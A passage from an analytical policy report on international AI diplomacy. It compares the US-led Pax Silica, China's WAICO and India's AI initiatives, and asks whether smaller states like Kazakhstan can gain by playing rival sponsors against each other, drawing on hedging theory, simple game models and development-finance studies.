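The group's method makes Indian dissent hard to detect. India can have a line removed before the chair speaks, which leaves no public trace, or it can make a separate statement afterwards. India's speech on AI to the Security Council in 2025 and Jaishankar's speeches in 2026 were close to the group's usual demands and barely covered rules for frontier models, where disagreement would be more likely.

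When developing countries stay united at the UN, they mostly win roles in running the process. Under the 2025 resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue each have two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country. This requirement is useful because co-chairs influence the agenda and the final summary, but it does not settle what the developing-country co-chair should ask for.

### Is this a usable common position?

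A usable position would let a diplomat at the Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027 decide which proposals to accept. The BRICS texts would help somewhat with access. If a rich country proposed limits on AI that cut off chips for hospitals and universities, the diplomat could oppose them by citing every country's right to develop and use AI. The diplomat could welcome a proposal for a computing fund, but would not know from them how large the fund should be, or whether China and the UAE should pay into it as well as the United States.

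The texts do not settle whether testing should be mandatory. Governments can accurately quote the 2025 statement for either position, citing the leaders' support for safety and human oversight to argue for mandatory testing, or the references to national policies and sovereignty to argue against it.

The BRICS members' common position on institutions conflicts with their own conduct. Their leaders' 2025 statement opposed duplication of the UN's work, yet seven of the 11 members have signed up to WAICO. WAICO's supporters can argue that it helps the UN by providing training and technology, and India can say much the same about its summit. But if another country proposed a frontier safety body outside the UN, BRICS diplomats could cite the 2025 statement to oppose it, and the proposer could reply by pointing to what the members themselves have done.

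## Is the contest between the United States and China the stronger cause of division?

The contest between the United States and China divides countries' memberships much more sharply than India–China rivalry does. Of the 37 named WAICO signatories, 19 endorsed India's AI Impact Declaration, but only one, Kazakhstan, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. But so far the split is mostly between rich American allies and developing countries, and it does not match governments' views on frontier safety.

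### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members sign a non-binding declaration in return for access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, and the United States hopes to move them towards joint projects and export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the coalition as the front end of an effort to promote the American "technology stack", the chips, cloud services and models that a country can buy as a package. It notes that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once.

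Ten countries joined Pax Silica in the week of its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members, though other lists treat Taiwan as an observer. Bean also records complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits, since Canada and Mexico are not members.

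At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and want private investors to widen access to compute. The text does not mention safety or risk, and it does not bar signatories from joining other groupings.

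The signatories use the word "trusted" six times without defining it. For example, they want innovation in "trusted AI models", both open and closed. A government could therefore sign the statement and keep using a Chinese open-weight model, unless the United States decides that no Chinese model can be trusted.

### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories. US officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that a country could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, and the passages Reuters quoted did not name WAICO. But a US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance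 a competing vision.

In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to make up for Pax Silica's lack of binding rules. But some of the 35 countries had signed only the June statement and had not made the kind of commitment the letter describes. For them, the letter would mainly be a warning about what joining Pax Silica later would require.

The State Department does not appear to have sent the letter. In September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that the United States had formally asked Kazakhstan to choose. On 9 November, Alekeyev's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) reported that the letter was still unsent and its wording might change.

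The message may have reached Kazakhstan anyway. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) cites a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August. He reportedly expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Kazakhstan's reply is not public.

The leak may also have discouraged other countries from joining WAICO, which gained no signatories between mid-August and early November. A simpler possible explanation is that the governments keenest to join had already done so by early August.

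### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan's support for WAICO predates Pax Silica. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev backed China's proposal for an AI organisation on a visit to Beijing in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan*. The United States launched its coalition three months later.

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and Tokayev sat beside Xi at China's AI conference. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both Pax Silica and WAICO was not a mistake, but that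 Kazakhstan probably hadn't expected the United States to object.

Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence before it could launch the first, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Researchers built its two flagship Kazakh-language models on open weights from the American company Meta, but Kazakhstan launched another national model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, including projects with Huawei.

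American and Chinese companies both have plans for Data Center Valley, a cluster of data centres that Kazakhstan is building at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. The American developer Firebird, a partner of Nvidia, has signed framework agreements for a planned investment of $10 billion and 100,000 graphics processing units. The Chinese deals from July also include work on the site. American officials worried about Chinese access to advanced chips would have reason to look closely at that arrangement.

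Kazakhstan has kept working with both sides since the leak. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, its academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to develop an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Soon afterwards, Tokayev told China's state news agency that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with China's. The Times of Central Asia warns that nobody has established a link between this remark and the draft letter.

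The American projects also went ahead. On 2 October, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh partners signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. By 9 November, Kazakhstan had still not commented publicly on the letter. According to Alekeyev, Kazakhstan offers the United States a platform for promoting American norms and offers China its presence in a new institution.

Kazakhstan, the only country known to be in both Pax Silica and WAICO, has not had to leave either. Its case is limited evidence of what other countries could do, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of critical minerals, and the United States set up Pax Silica partly to secure such supplies. Expelling Kazakhstan would work against one of the coalition's purposes. A country such as Togo or Laos would have less protection. The United States also has not enforced its demand, so nobody knows what Kazakhstan would do if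 it had to give up either American chips or WAICO.

### How much do Pax Silica and WAICO overlap?

RUSI counted 25 Pax Silica signatories in October and found that only Kazakhstan also belonged to WAICO. Excluding the European Union, 24 of the signatories are states. If those states had been chosen at random from the UN's members, an average of between four and five would also have belonged to WAICO, and the chance of one or none would have been only about 3%. By contrast, the overlap between WAICO and India's declaration was slightly larger than chance would produce.

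Comparison with chance is a lenient test here, because Pax Silica's members include Japan, Australia, South Korea and other close American allies that would probably have avoided a Chinese-led organisation anyway. Their absence from WAICO is not a division within the Global South.

Among developing countries the pattern is much weaker. At least four G77 members besides India belong to Pax Silica (Argentina, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE), and none of the four has signed with WAICO. But only about 22% of G77 members have signed, so four picked at random would include no signatories more than a third of the time. Most G77 members also have no membership in a US-led group to lose.

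The low overlap is therefore good evidence that two separate camps exist worldwide, but not that they have split developing countries from one another. That could change if the United States recruits more developing countries. It has already invited Bangladesh, which had planned to become a WAICO observer.

### Is India aligned with Washington or opposed to Beijing?

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, during its own AI summit. On the same day, it signed a bilateral addendum with the United States, the joint statement on the "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership", according to Gulf Today (2026). This is separate from the similarly named AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 governments signed in June. India certainly signed the February statement, but it is less certain that it signed the June one. A June signature would add little, because India had already accepted a very similar partnership.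 In November, India also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.

Indian and American officials both described Pax Silica as a partnership of free nations, which leaves little room for China. Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* quotes a ministry statement that "nations committed to freedom, partnership, and long-term resilience" would build the technology. Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* reports that Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, spoke of technologies that free nations develop and control, and presented India's accession as the next step after a trade agreement.

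Ties to Washington may not be what kept India out of WAICO. When the Shanghai agreement opened for signature in July, US officials had not publicly told anyone to stay away. Kazakhstan signed with both sides within three weeks, and according to The Times of Central Asia, this caused no open conflict until the draft letter. India could have tried the same. But American officials may have warned India privately, or India may have foreseen an objection that Kazakhstan did not.

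India's behaviour a year earlier also points to rivalry with China. In August 2025, the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, and relations between the two countries were unusually bad. Pax Silica did not exist yet, so India had no place in it to protect. Days after the tariff increase, Modi went to China for the Tianjin summit that Tokayev also attended. Tokayev used his trip to back China's proposed AI organisation, but India is not known to have done so. India was then preparing its own AI summit and had little reason to help a competing host.

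Other countries' choices suggest that closeness to the United States predicts whether a state joins WAICO better than territorial disputes with China do. Vietnam joined despite its maritime dispute with China. Qatar and the UAE, which belong to Pax Silica, did not join, although they have no territorial dispute with China. But none of these states competes with China to lead the developing world, so they cannot show how much that competition affects India.

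The two causes are also connected. India wants American partners partly because it fears depending on China for minerals and technology, and the United States values India partly as a counterweight to China. If the 2020 border clash pushed India towards American supply chains, and India then stayed out of WAICO to keep its place in them, American expectations would be the immediate cause of its absence. But without its rivalry with China, India might never have had to consider those expectations.

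India's future decisions could distinguish the two explanations more clearly. If the United States announced that dual membership was acceptable and India still avoided WAICO, rivalry with China would be the more likely reason. A similar body led by Brazil and opposed by the United States would be an even better test. Joining it would suggest that India's main objection to WAICO is China's role, while staying out would suggest that India is mainly concerned about the US reaction.

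### What the three sponsors ask of their partners

The United States is the only one of the three known to have considered an explicit demand for exclusivity.

| Sponsor | What partners accept | Must they avoid rival groupings? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding declaration on supply chains, and cooperation with "trusted" partners. | The June statement contains no such rule. The unsent draft letter does. |
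| China | A treaty with annual contributions, and coordination of AI strategies, rules and standards. | No known demand. |
| India | A voluntary declaration. | No. Participants agreed to complement other initiatives. |

China's tolerance serves its interests. Many of the countries it courts already depend on American chips, so if they had to choose one side, China might lose them. According to Azattyq Asia, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop sowing discord by asking countries to pick a side. Because China has the weaker offer in chips, it would probably object to that choice whatever it thought about openness.

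China can also pressure partners without a membership rule. It used its near-monopoly over some critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, and it has been considering limits on foreign access to its leading AI models. Haidar (2026) reports in *Experts* that China also wants closer coordination on technical standards. This could make it expensive for members to switch to American suppliers, even without a ban.

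India has little AI technology to withhold from a state that ignores its wishes. Such a state would risk damaging its wider relationship with India, which matters a great deal to Bhutan and Nepal, but it would not lose access to advanced chips or a leading model.

### Chips, income and hopes for an AI industry

Dependence on American technology explains some of the caution about WAICO. In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). That effort suggests G42 has a lot to lose. But Kazakhstan, which also relies on American chips, joined WAICO, and so did Malaysia, which hosts large data centres for American cloud companies.

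Dependence can also make a second supplier more attractive. Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, reports that foreign users briefly faced curbs on access to Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to protect infrastructure. Even if the curbs were justified, a foreign health ministry that had built its services on one of these models would have learned that it could lose access for reasons outside its control.

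Income would produce some of the difference between the two groupings even without pressure from Washington, because price matters more to poorer countries. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China offered much cheaper open-source models. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, according to Eurasianet. Uzbekistan has joined WAICO and also wants closer cooperation with the United States on AI. Singapore or Qatar could more easily pay for American technology alone.

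Ambitious plans for AI give some governments another reason not to choose between the United States and China. RUSI reports that Kazakhstan depends heavily on oil and wants AI to become an export industry. It needs American chips to build that industry, but it also benefits from Chinese investment and engineering. A single supplier could be enough for a government with smaller plans, such as a chatbot for its tax office.

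### Does the contest divide views on frontier safety?

Some governments in the American camp also support strict rules. In June, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Three months later, leaders or ministers from all three signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Kenya and South Africa, both in WAICO, also signed it.

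The three governments may have seen no contradiction, since a country can want light regulation for most AI companies and compulsory tests for the few that train the most powerful models. They may also have taken one of the two texts lightly, because neither is binding. Either way, the American statement did not keep them from joining a position that some of China's partners also support.

The United States offers its partners a voluntary alternative to mandatory testing. At the White House on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules for safe AI development that Alekeyev treats as part of Pax Silica. A government that had signed the Call could welcome these rules as a first step. It could also decide they were enough and stop asking for mandatory tests, which would weaken the Call even if no one withdrew from it.

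Pressure over which organisations countries join could do more damage. The phrase "duplicative initiatives" in the draft letter is vague enough to cover organisations other than WAICO, and the United States already opposes global governance of AI. If US officials applied the phrase to a new international body for testing frontier models, Kazakhstan and the UAE might have to choose between American chips and an institution they had asked the UN to explore. No official has publicly proposed this, but it would split developing countries over frontier safety even if they agreed about the risks.

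## When can a smaller state gain by playing two rivals against each other?

A smaller state gains most from two rivals when each would offer it concessions to keep the other out. India and China rarely compete this way in AI, because neither is known to demand that its partners work only with it. Research on development finance also suggests that India responds to Chinese projects but China does not respond to Indian ones.

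### Hedging and bidding

Many small states avoid choosing between large ones, which international relations scholars call hedging. Kuik Cheng-Chwee's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* defines it as seeking insurance when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. A hedging state signals that it is not taking sides and spreads its economic and security ties widely. It also combines measures that offset one another, so that it has a fallback if a relationship goes wrong. For example, a government might buy Chinese telecoms equipment, train with the American navy and refuse to criticise either country.

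Kuik distinguishes hedging from balancing, in which a state sides with one power against another, and from bandwagoning, in which it sides with and defers to a rising or threatening power. Australia balances against China. Malaysia and Vietnam hedge, even though they, unlike Australia, have claims in the South China Sea. According to UKM, Kuik's university, whether a state hedges depends on how certain it is about its main threat and its main ally's support, while domestic politics shapes how it hedges. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) calls hedging the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers when they face uncertainty.

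Neutrality is narrower than hedging. A neutral state could turn down both the Indian and the Chinese AI programmes, whereas a hedging state would probably join both. Scholars disagree about how the two are related. Kuik treats active neutrality as one part of hedging, but *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* gives Evelyn Goh's definition, in which hedging is what states do when they cannot decide on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality.

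Domestic politics can also lead a state to hedge. Kuik finds in *Explaining Hedging* that Malaysia stays neutral overall mainly to keep out of other states' conflicts, but that its individual partnerships contradict one another mainly because the leaders of its multi-ethnic society need several sources of legitimacy.

A state that hedges between rivals wants to limit its losses, whereas a state that plays them against each other wants better offers. To get them, it usually has to offer one side something that the other then cannot have. Kuik argues that governments avoid the word "hedging" partly because using it would signal distrust and so increase the risks they hope to reduce. A government that plays rivals against each other, however, has to make sure each knows the other is competing for its support. It also has no exclusive support to offer if it has convinced everyone that it will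 never take sides.

Kazakhstan's membership of both Pax Silica and WAICO is therefore good evidence of hedging, but not of successful bidding.

### What gives a state leverage

A state has leverage over two rivals when both want its support and it can replace one's offer with the other's, credibly threaten to switch, and negotiate.

A smaller state can get better terms from a rival only if that rival needs it. The World Bank seems to need borrowers. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, reports an argument that the Bank's managers judge staff by their ability to lend the money set aside for their region, so a borrower who goes elsewhere is a problem for them. A training programme with more applicants than places, by contrast, can still fill every place if one state goes elsewhere.

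Angola's experience, described in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez, 2015), shows why it matters whether one offer can replace another. When Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank planned to finance reconstruction, but they wanted the government to become more transparent and to stop using oil as security for short-term loans. China then offered an oil-backed loan of $2 billion, and Angola took it instead. The Chinese loan could replace the other financing because both were money for rebuilding.

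The Democratic Republic of the Congo was less free to choose. In 2008 it negotiated a $9.2 billion deal to give Chinese companies minerals in exchange for infrastructure. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. China's offer could not replace that relief, so the government cut the loan to $3 billion and no longer offered mining assets as security.

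A threat to switch also has to be believable. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* compares Pakistan with Argentina. By 2017 China had funded 280 projects in Pakistan, and the two governments voted alike at the UN, so the World Bank had reason to think that Pakistan could turn to China for more funding. Argentina got its first Chinese projects only in 2007 and had voted quite differently from China, so the same threat would not have been credible, particularly in the early years. But close ties to one rival help a state only when it bargains with the other. Pakistan can use its ties to China in talks with the World Bank, but it can hardly put pressure on China by threatening to turn to India.

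Finally, officials have to know what each offer is worth. A free data centre may come with electricity and maintenance bills that the country cannot afford. If the health ministry accepts one sponsor's system and the tax office accepts another's before anyone compares them, the government loses its bargaining position without realising it. The government also needs time, and it cannot wait for a second bid if it has to pay salaries next month.

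### An auction between a strong and a weak bidder

Suppose a small state's exclusive support in AI diplomacy is worth 10 to China and 4 to India, in invented units. The two can outbid each other until the offers reach 4, beyond which India would give up more than the support is worth to it. China then wins by offering slightly more than 4 and keeps a gain of nearly 6.

How much the state gets depends on what the weaker bidder would offer. If the state's support became worth 20 to China, the state would still get little more than 4. If that support instead became worth 7 to India, the state would get about 7. So a small state that wants better terms from China gains more from a higher Indian bid than from greater Chinese interest.

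Even if a skilled negotiator asks for part of the remaining 6, China can refuse without much risk because it knows the state's only alternative is India's 4.

Switching costs further reduce what the state can get. Suppose it already uses Chinese systems, and moving to Indian ones would cost it 2 in retraining and new software. India's best offer is then worth only 2 to the state, so China can keep the state's support by offering slightly more than that.

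A third bidder can make India's bid irrelevant. If the United States valued the same support at 9, the winning bid would rise to about 9 whether or not India took part.

All of this assumes that the winner gets exclusive support. If neither sponsor objects to the other, the state can accept both standard offers. With a Chinese package worth 2 and an Indian one worth 1, it gets 3. China has no reason to raise its package to 4, because the state has already accepted it. The total is lower than the winning bid in the auction, but the state keeps two partners and has a fallback if one of them disappoints it.

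Smaller states dealing with India and China on AI are much closer to this second case. The rivals might still improve their offers to win popularity or contracts, but they are under less pressure to do so when they wouldn't lose the country by making a poor offer.

### How one state's gain can cost the group

Suppose two small states, A and B, jointly demand that AI companies let independent experts test their models. Each state that keeps the demand adds 3 to both states' benefits. A sponsor that opposes the demand pays 4 to any state that drops it.

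| | B holds | B breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 6 each | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| A breaks away | A gets 7, B gets 3 | 4 each |

A gains 1 by breaking away, whatever B does, because it loses its own contribution of 3 and receives 4. B faces the same choice. If both break away, each ends up with 4 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because A would gain by breaking away even if it were certain that B would not.

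Competition between sponsors can create the dilemma. Suppose only one sponsor is active and offers 2 for breaking away. Each state does better to hold, and each gets 6. If a second sponsor arrives and the bidding raises the payment to 4, both states break away and each gets 4. Both are worse off despite the better offers, because using their individual leverage has destroyed their collective leverage.

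Repeated negotiations can keep the states from abandoning their joint demand. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each would stop cooperating for good if the other broke away. A state that breaks away then gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year. Each state does better by keeping to the demand as long as it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. A government that expects to lose the next election may value later years less than this, and so may break away.

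Small states can also bargain together. Kuik (2022) calls hedging through regional institutions "group hedging". A body such as ASEAN could negotiate one compute deal for all its members and reject any offer that required a member to abandon a joint position.

If the payment had no condition attached, each state could take the 4, keep supporting the demand and get 10. India and China are not known to have paid any state to abandon a joint position on frontier safety, so the dilemma is a danger to watch for.

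### India follows China, but China does not follow India

Development finance offers a better test of these ideas than AI does, because researchers have years of project records. The most direct study of the two rivals, *Does India Use Development Finance to Compete With China?* (Asmus-Bluhm, Eichenauer and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,196 projects that the Indian government financed in 93 countries from 2007 to 2014. The financing came from India's Export-Import (Exim) Bank, which mainly pursues commercial goals, and the foreign ministry, whose aid follows political interests more closely.

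The researchers compared the timing and location of these projects with China's across 2,333 provinces in 123 countries to see whether a new Chinese project in a province made an Indian one more likely the next year. Their preferred method compares each province with itself over time and accounts for anything that affects a whole country in a given year, such as a change of government.

The average province had a 0.5% chance of receiving a new loan from India's Exim Bank in a given year. A Chinese project in the previous year raised that chance by 0.8 percentage points. That more than doubled the chance, but it meant only about one additional province with an Indian loan for every 125 with a new Chinese project.

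India and China might choose the same province because it has the same attractions for both, or India might copy a lender that knows the place better. Several checks point towards competition instead:

- Future Chinese projects did not predict Indian loans, so the Indian loans seem to be a response.
- The response was stronger where people approved more of India's leaders relative to China's. India may have been defending an advantage there.
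- It was also stronger in countries to which India and China exported similar goods.

The researchers also found no significant response within the same sector, where copying should be easiest to see. This does not rule out copying, because the estimate for energy projects was 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the overall effect, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Indian foreign ministry aid followed Chinese projects in India's neighbourhood, but not in the average country. The researchers defined the neighbourhood as the members of BIMSTEC, a Bay of Bengal group that includes Bangladesh, Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka. There, a Chinese project raised the chance of Indian aid by 4.7 percentage points. The average chance across all provinces was 3.7%.

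Asmus-Bluhm and colleagues found no evidence that Indian projects attracted Chinese ones. A government could apparently use a Chinese road project to interest India in a loan, but not an Indian loan to get more from China. This fits the auction example if China seldom saw India as a serious rival bidder.

The study also measures where projects went, not their interest rates or conditions, so it shows that rivalry brought some places an additional lender but not that it brought them better terms. India's motive is also uncertain. One Exim Bank official told the researchers that countering Chinese influence was a consideration in approving loans, while other interviewees in Delhi called the idea a "media myth".

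### Did Chinese money soften the World Bank's terms?

Hernandez studied terms directly, although China's competitor was the World Bank, not India. The sample covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. The data on Chinese aid start in 2000 and come from media reports. Hernandez counted the conditions the World Bank attached to each project, such as reforms to taxes or state-owned companies, and checked whether countries with more Chinese aid had fewer of them a year later.

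Hernandez reports 16% fewer conditions when Chinese aid rises by one log point, or to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The result is not significant in one version of the analysis, but it becomes significant again when Hernandez includes other new donors separately. The abstract of the journal version, Hernandez (2017), reports 15% fewer conditions for every "percentage-point" of Chinese aid, which makes the effect sound much stronger than it is.

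Even the 16% may be far too high. The other estimates in Hernandez's results table look like numbers of conditions. For example, each additional policy field that a loan covers goes with about 1.3 more conditions. If the estimate for China is also a number of conditions, it means about 0.15 fewer conditions per project, or roughly 1% of a typical total. Hernandez's method of converting the estimates into percentages also yields a 219% increase in conditions from slightly more French aid, which is hard to believe.

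Indian aid had no significant effect on World Bank conditions. This is weak evidence that India was unimportant, because Hernandez had Indian data only from 2005 and India gave much less than China. The effect of China's presence appeared in low-income countries, not in the middle-income countries that Hernandez expected to gain the most because they should be better at bargaining. Perhaps China's particular interest in low-income countries made up for their weaker bargaining position.

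Later researchers disagree about the effect. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) found no significant link between Chinese aid and the number of conditions on World Bank loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018. They were studying American influence and included Chinese aid only as a control. Countries that voted with the United States at the UN faced fewer conditions, and the most distant voting record was associated with about 30% more conditions than the closest. A borrower may therefore get fewer conditions by siding with the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, than by finding another lender.

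Maroof's results could explain part of the disagreement. In a sample of 132 countries, more Chinese aid was associated with fewer binding conditions in Africa but had no significant effect elsewhere. A global average could easily hide an African effect.

McLean argues that a borrower's bargaining power depends on whether it could credibly turn to China. Across 807 World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017, countries that voted like China at the UN, or had more Chinese projects, faced fewer conditions, including those that might threaten a government's hold on power, such as reforms to public administration. But a government that votes with China may also resist such reforms for its own reasons, so the result does not prove that the threat of turning to China led to fewer conditions.

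### How far the findings apply to AI

Chinese money probably softened the World Bank's terms in parts of Africa, though perhaps only slightly. Competition from India seems less likely to soften China's terms in AI.

AI offers are harder to substitute for one another than loans are. Indian and Chinese loans can pay for the same bridge, but an Indian training course cannot replace the language model a hospital needs. A state's leverage should be greatest where both countries offer something similar, such as training for officials or software for public services. Open-weight models give it little to bargain over, because anyone can download them.

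Switching suppliers can also be harder in AI than in road finance. A country that borrowed from China for one road can borrow from India for the next, but a tax office that has built its services around one company's cloud may need years to move. A government's bargaining power is strongest before it signs the first contract. Open standards and models that run on several kinds of hardware would help it keep some of that power afterwards.

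A single state's support may also matter little to a sponsor that mainly wants a long list of members. If China hopes for 40 members in WAICO, it can do without any one of them. A state has more to bargain with if it also has critical minerals or a large market.

India's Exim Bank responded more where Indian and Chinese exports were similar. In AI, China sells models and hardware that India mostly does not, so commercial competition should be weaker. The lending findings suggest that political competition is more likely in India's neighbourhood. If the same pattern holds for AI, a Chinese project in Nepal or Bangladesh should make an Indian one more likely, but it should not improve China's next offer.

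The data on Indian projects end in 2014, six years before the deaths at Galwan and India's ban on Chinese apps. India may now respond to China more strongly, and in more places, than those data show.

Leverage can also weaken safety. By turning to China, governments escaped conditions that included demands for transparency, which might have benefited their citizens. For example, one sponsor might pay for a medical chatbot only if the health ministry first tests it in local languages, while another requires no tests. The ministry could use the second offer to get the first sponsor to drop its condition, which would give the government terms it prefers but leave patients less safe.

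These studies all follow each borrower separately, so none of them can measure harm to a group. Ghana loses nothing when Nepal negotiates an easier loan. But if Nepal drops a joint demand for tests of frontier models, Ghana's chance of getting them falls too, and that loss would not appear in any record of Nepal's deal.

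## What have smaller states gained in compute, models and money?

Smaller states have gained most from Chinese AI models that anyone can download, and they did not have to bargain for them. China has also lent some of them money for data centres and promised training. India has mostly shared software for public services and trained officials. Neither country is known to have improved an AI offer because of the other.

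### Promises and deliveries

The table includes some offers of general digital infrastructure because a country needs data centres and usable records before it can do much with AI.

| Offer | Amount and date | Recipients and terms | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: open-weight models | Free downloads, including Kimi K3 in July 2026 | Anyone with suitable hardware, under each model's licence | Yes, on a large scale |
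| China: AI training | 5,000 places over five years, promised in July 2026 | Developing countries, with no published national quotas | No independent confirmation |
| China: weather warnings | Access to an AI system, promised in July 2026 | 30 countries | Unclear |
| China: data centres | About $83 million for Senegal and about $173 million for Kenya, including a smart-city project | Loans that the governments must repay, with Huawei as supplier | Both centres are running |
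| China: WAICO's matching platform | No amount, planned since July 2026 | Members, who pay annual contributions | Not yet |
| India: platforms in the AI Impact Declaration | No amount, February 2026 | Voluntary charter, shared tools and examples | Take-up unclear |
| India: subsidised compute | About 38,000 chips by late 2025, at about 65 rupees an hour each | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Yes in India, with no known share for foreigners |
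| India: digital identity | Grant of 3 billion rupees (about $36 million) | Sri Lanka, for a national identity system | India paid the first 15% in August 2023 |
| India: Social Impact Fund | $25 million, promised in August 2024 | Developing countries, for digital public infrastructure | Unclear |
| India: specialist training | 100 places, offered in August 2024 | Malaysians, for courses in cybersecurity, AI and machine learning | Unclear |

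The 5,000 training places have been widely reported, but Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026), China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) and Fortune (2026) all take the number from Xi's speech in Shanghai. Stanciuc notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. Since the programme runs for five years, it is too early to expect many of the places to have been provided. Course length would be a better test than the number of places, because a one-day seminar and a year at a Chinese university could each count as one place.

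WAICO's matching platform is further off, so a health ministry that needs software this year will have to find its own supplier. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that after China ratified the agreement in November, its foreign ministry said it would work on getting the organisation physically running.

At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. A collection of successes doesn't show how many projects failed or who paid for the ones that worked.

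Belt and Road News Network, a Chinese state outlet, reports that farm drones guided by China's BeiDou satellites cover 5,333 hectares in Mozambique's Gaza Province, and that rice yields there rose from about 2.3 tonnes a hectare to more than 6. If the figures are right, the farmers have gained a lot. But drones alone could hardly have more than doubled yields, so better seed, water and fertiliser probably account for much of the increase. Chinese companies were growing rice in the province long before China proposed WAICO.

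### What a free model costs

Chinese open-weight models are downloaded in enormous numbers, but estimates vary. Stanciuc cites Hugging Face figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Chatham House, relying on a newspaper report, puts Qwen's total at nearly one billion. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. None of these figures shows how many downloads came from developing countries.

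A free model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If each is compressed to half a byte, which is common, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so ten could hold the model but would have almost no memory left for running it. A practical installation would probably need 16 chips in two servers, which together cost more than half a million dollars before electricity and staff.

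Most ministries don't need a model that large, because a much smaller one that runs on a single server can translate forms or answer questions about vaccines. A UN report on financing AI capacity (2025) recommended that the countries with the least infrastructure start with a little local computing power and rent the rest from cloud companies. The money would have to come from aid, philanthropy or the countries' own taxes, because private investors would expect too low a return for the risk.

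Chinese models therefore help most where someone else has already provided the computers. China can copy a model for almost nothing, but it is not well placed to provide computers to everybody. It has far less computing power than the United States, and American export controls make it hard for China to buy more of the best chips, so giving chips to Kenya or Laos leaves fewer for Chinese developers.

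### India's compute and public software

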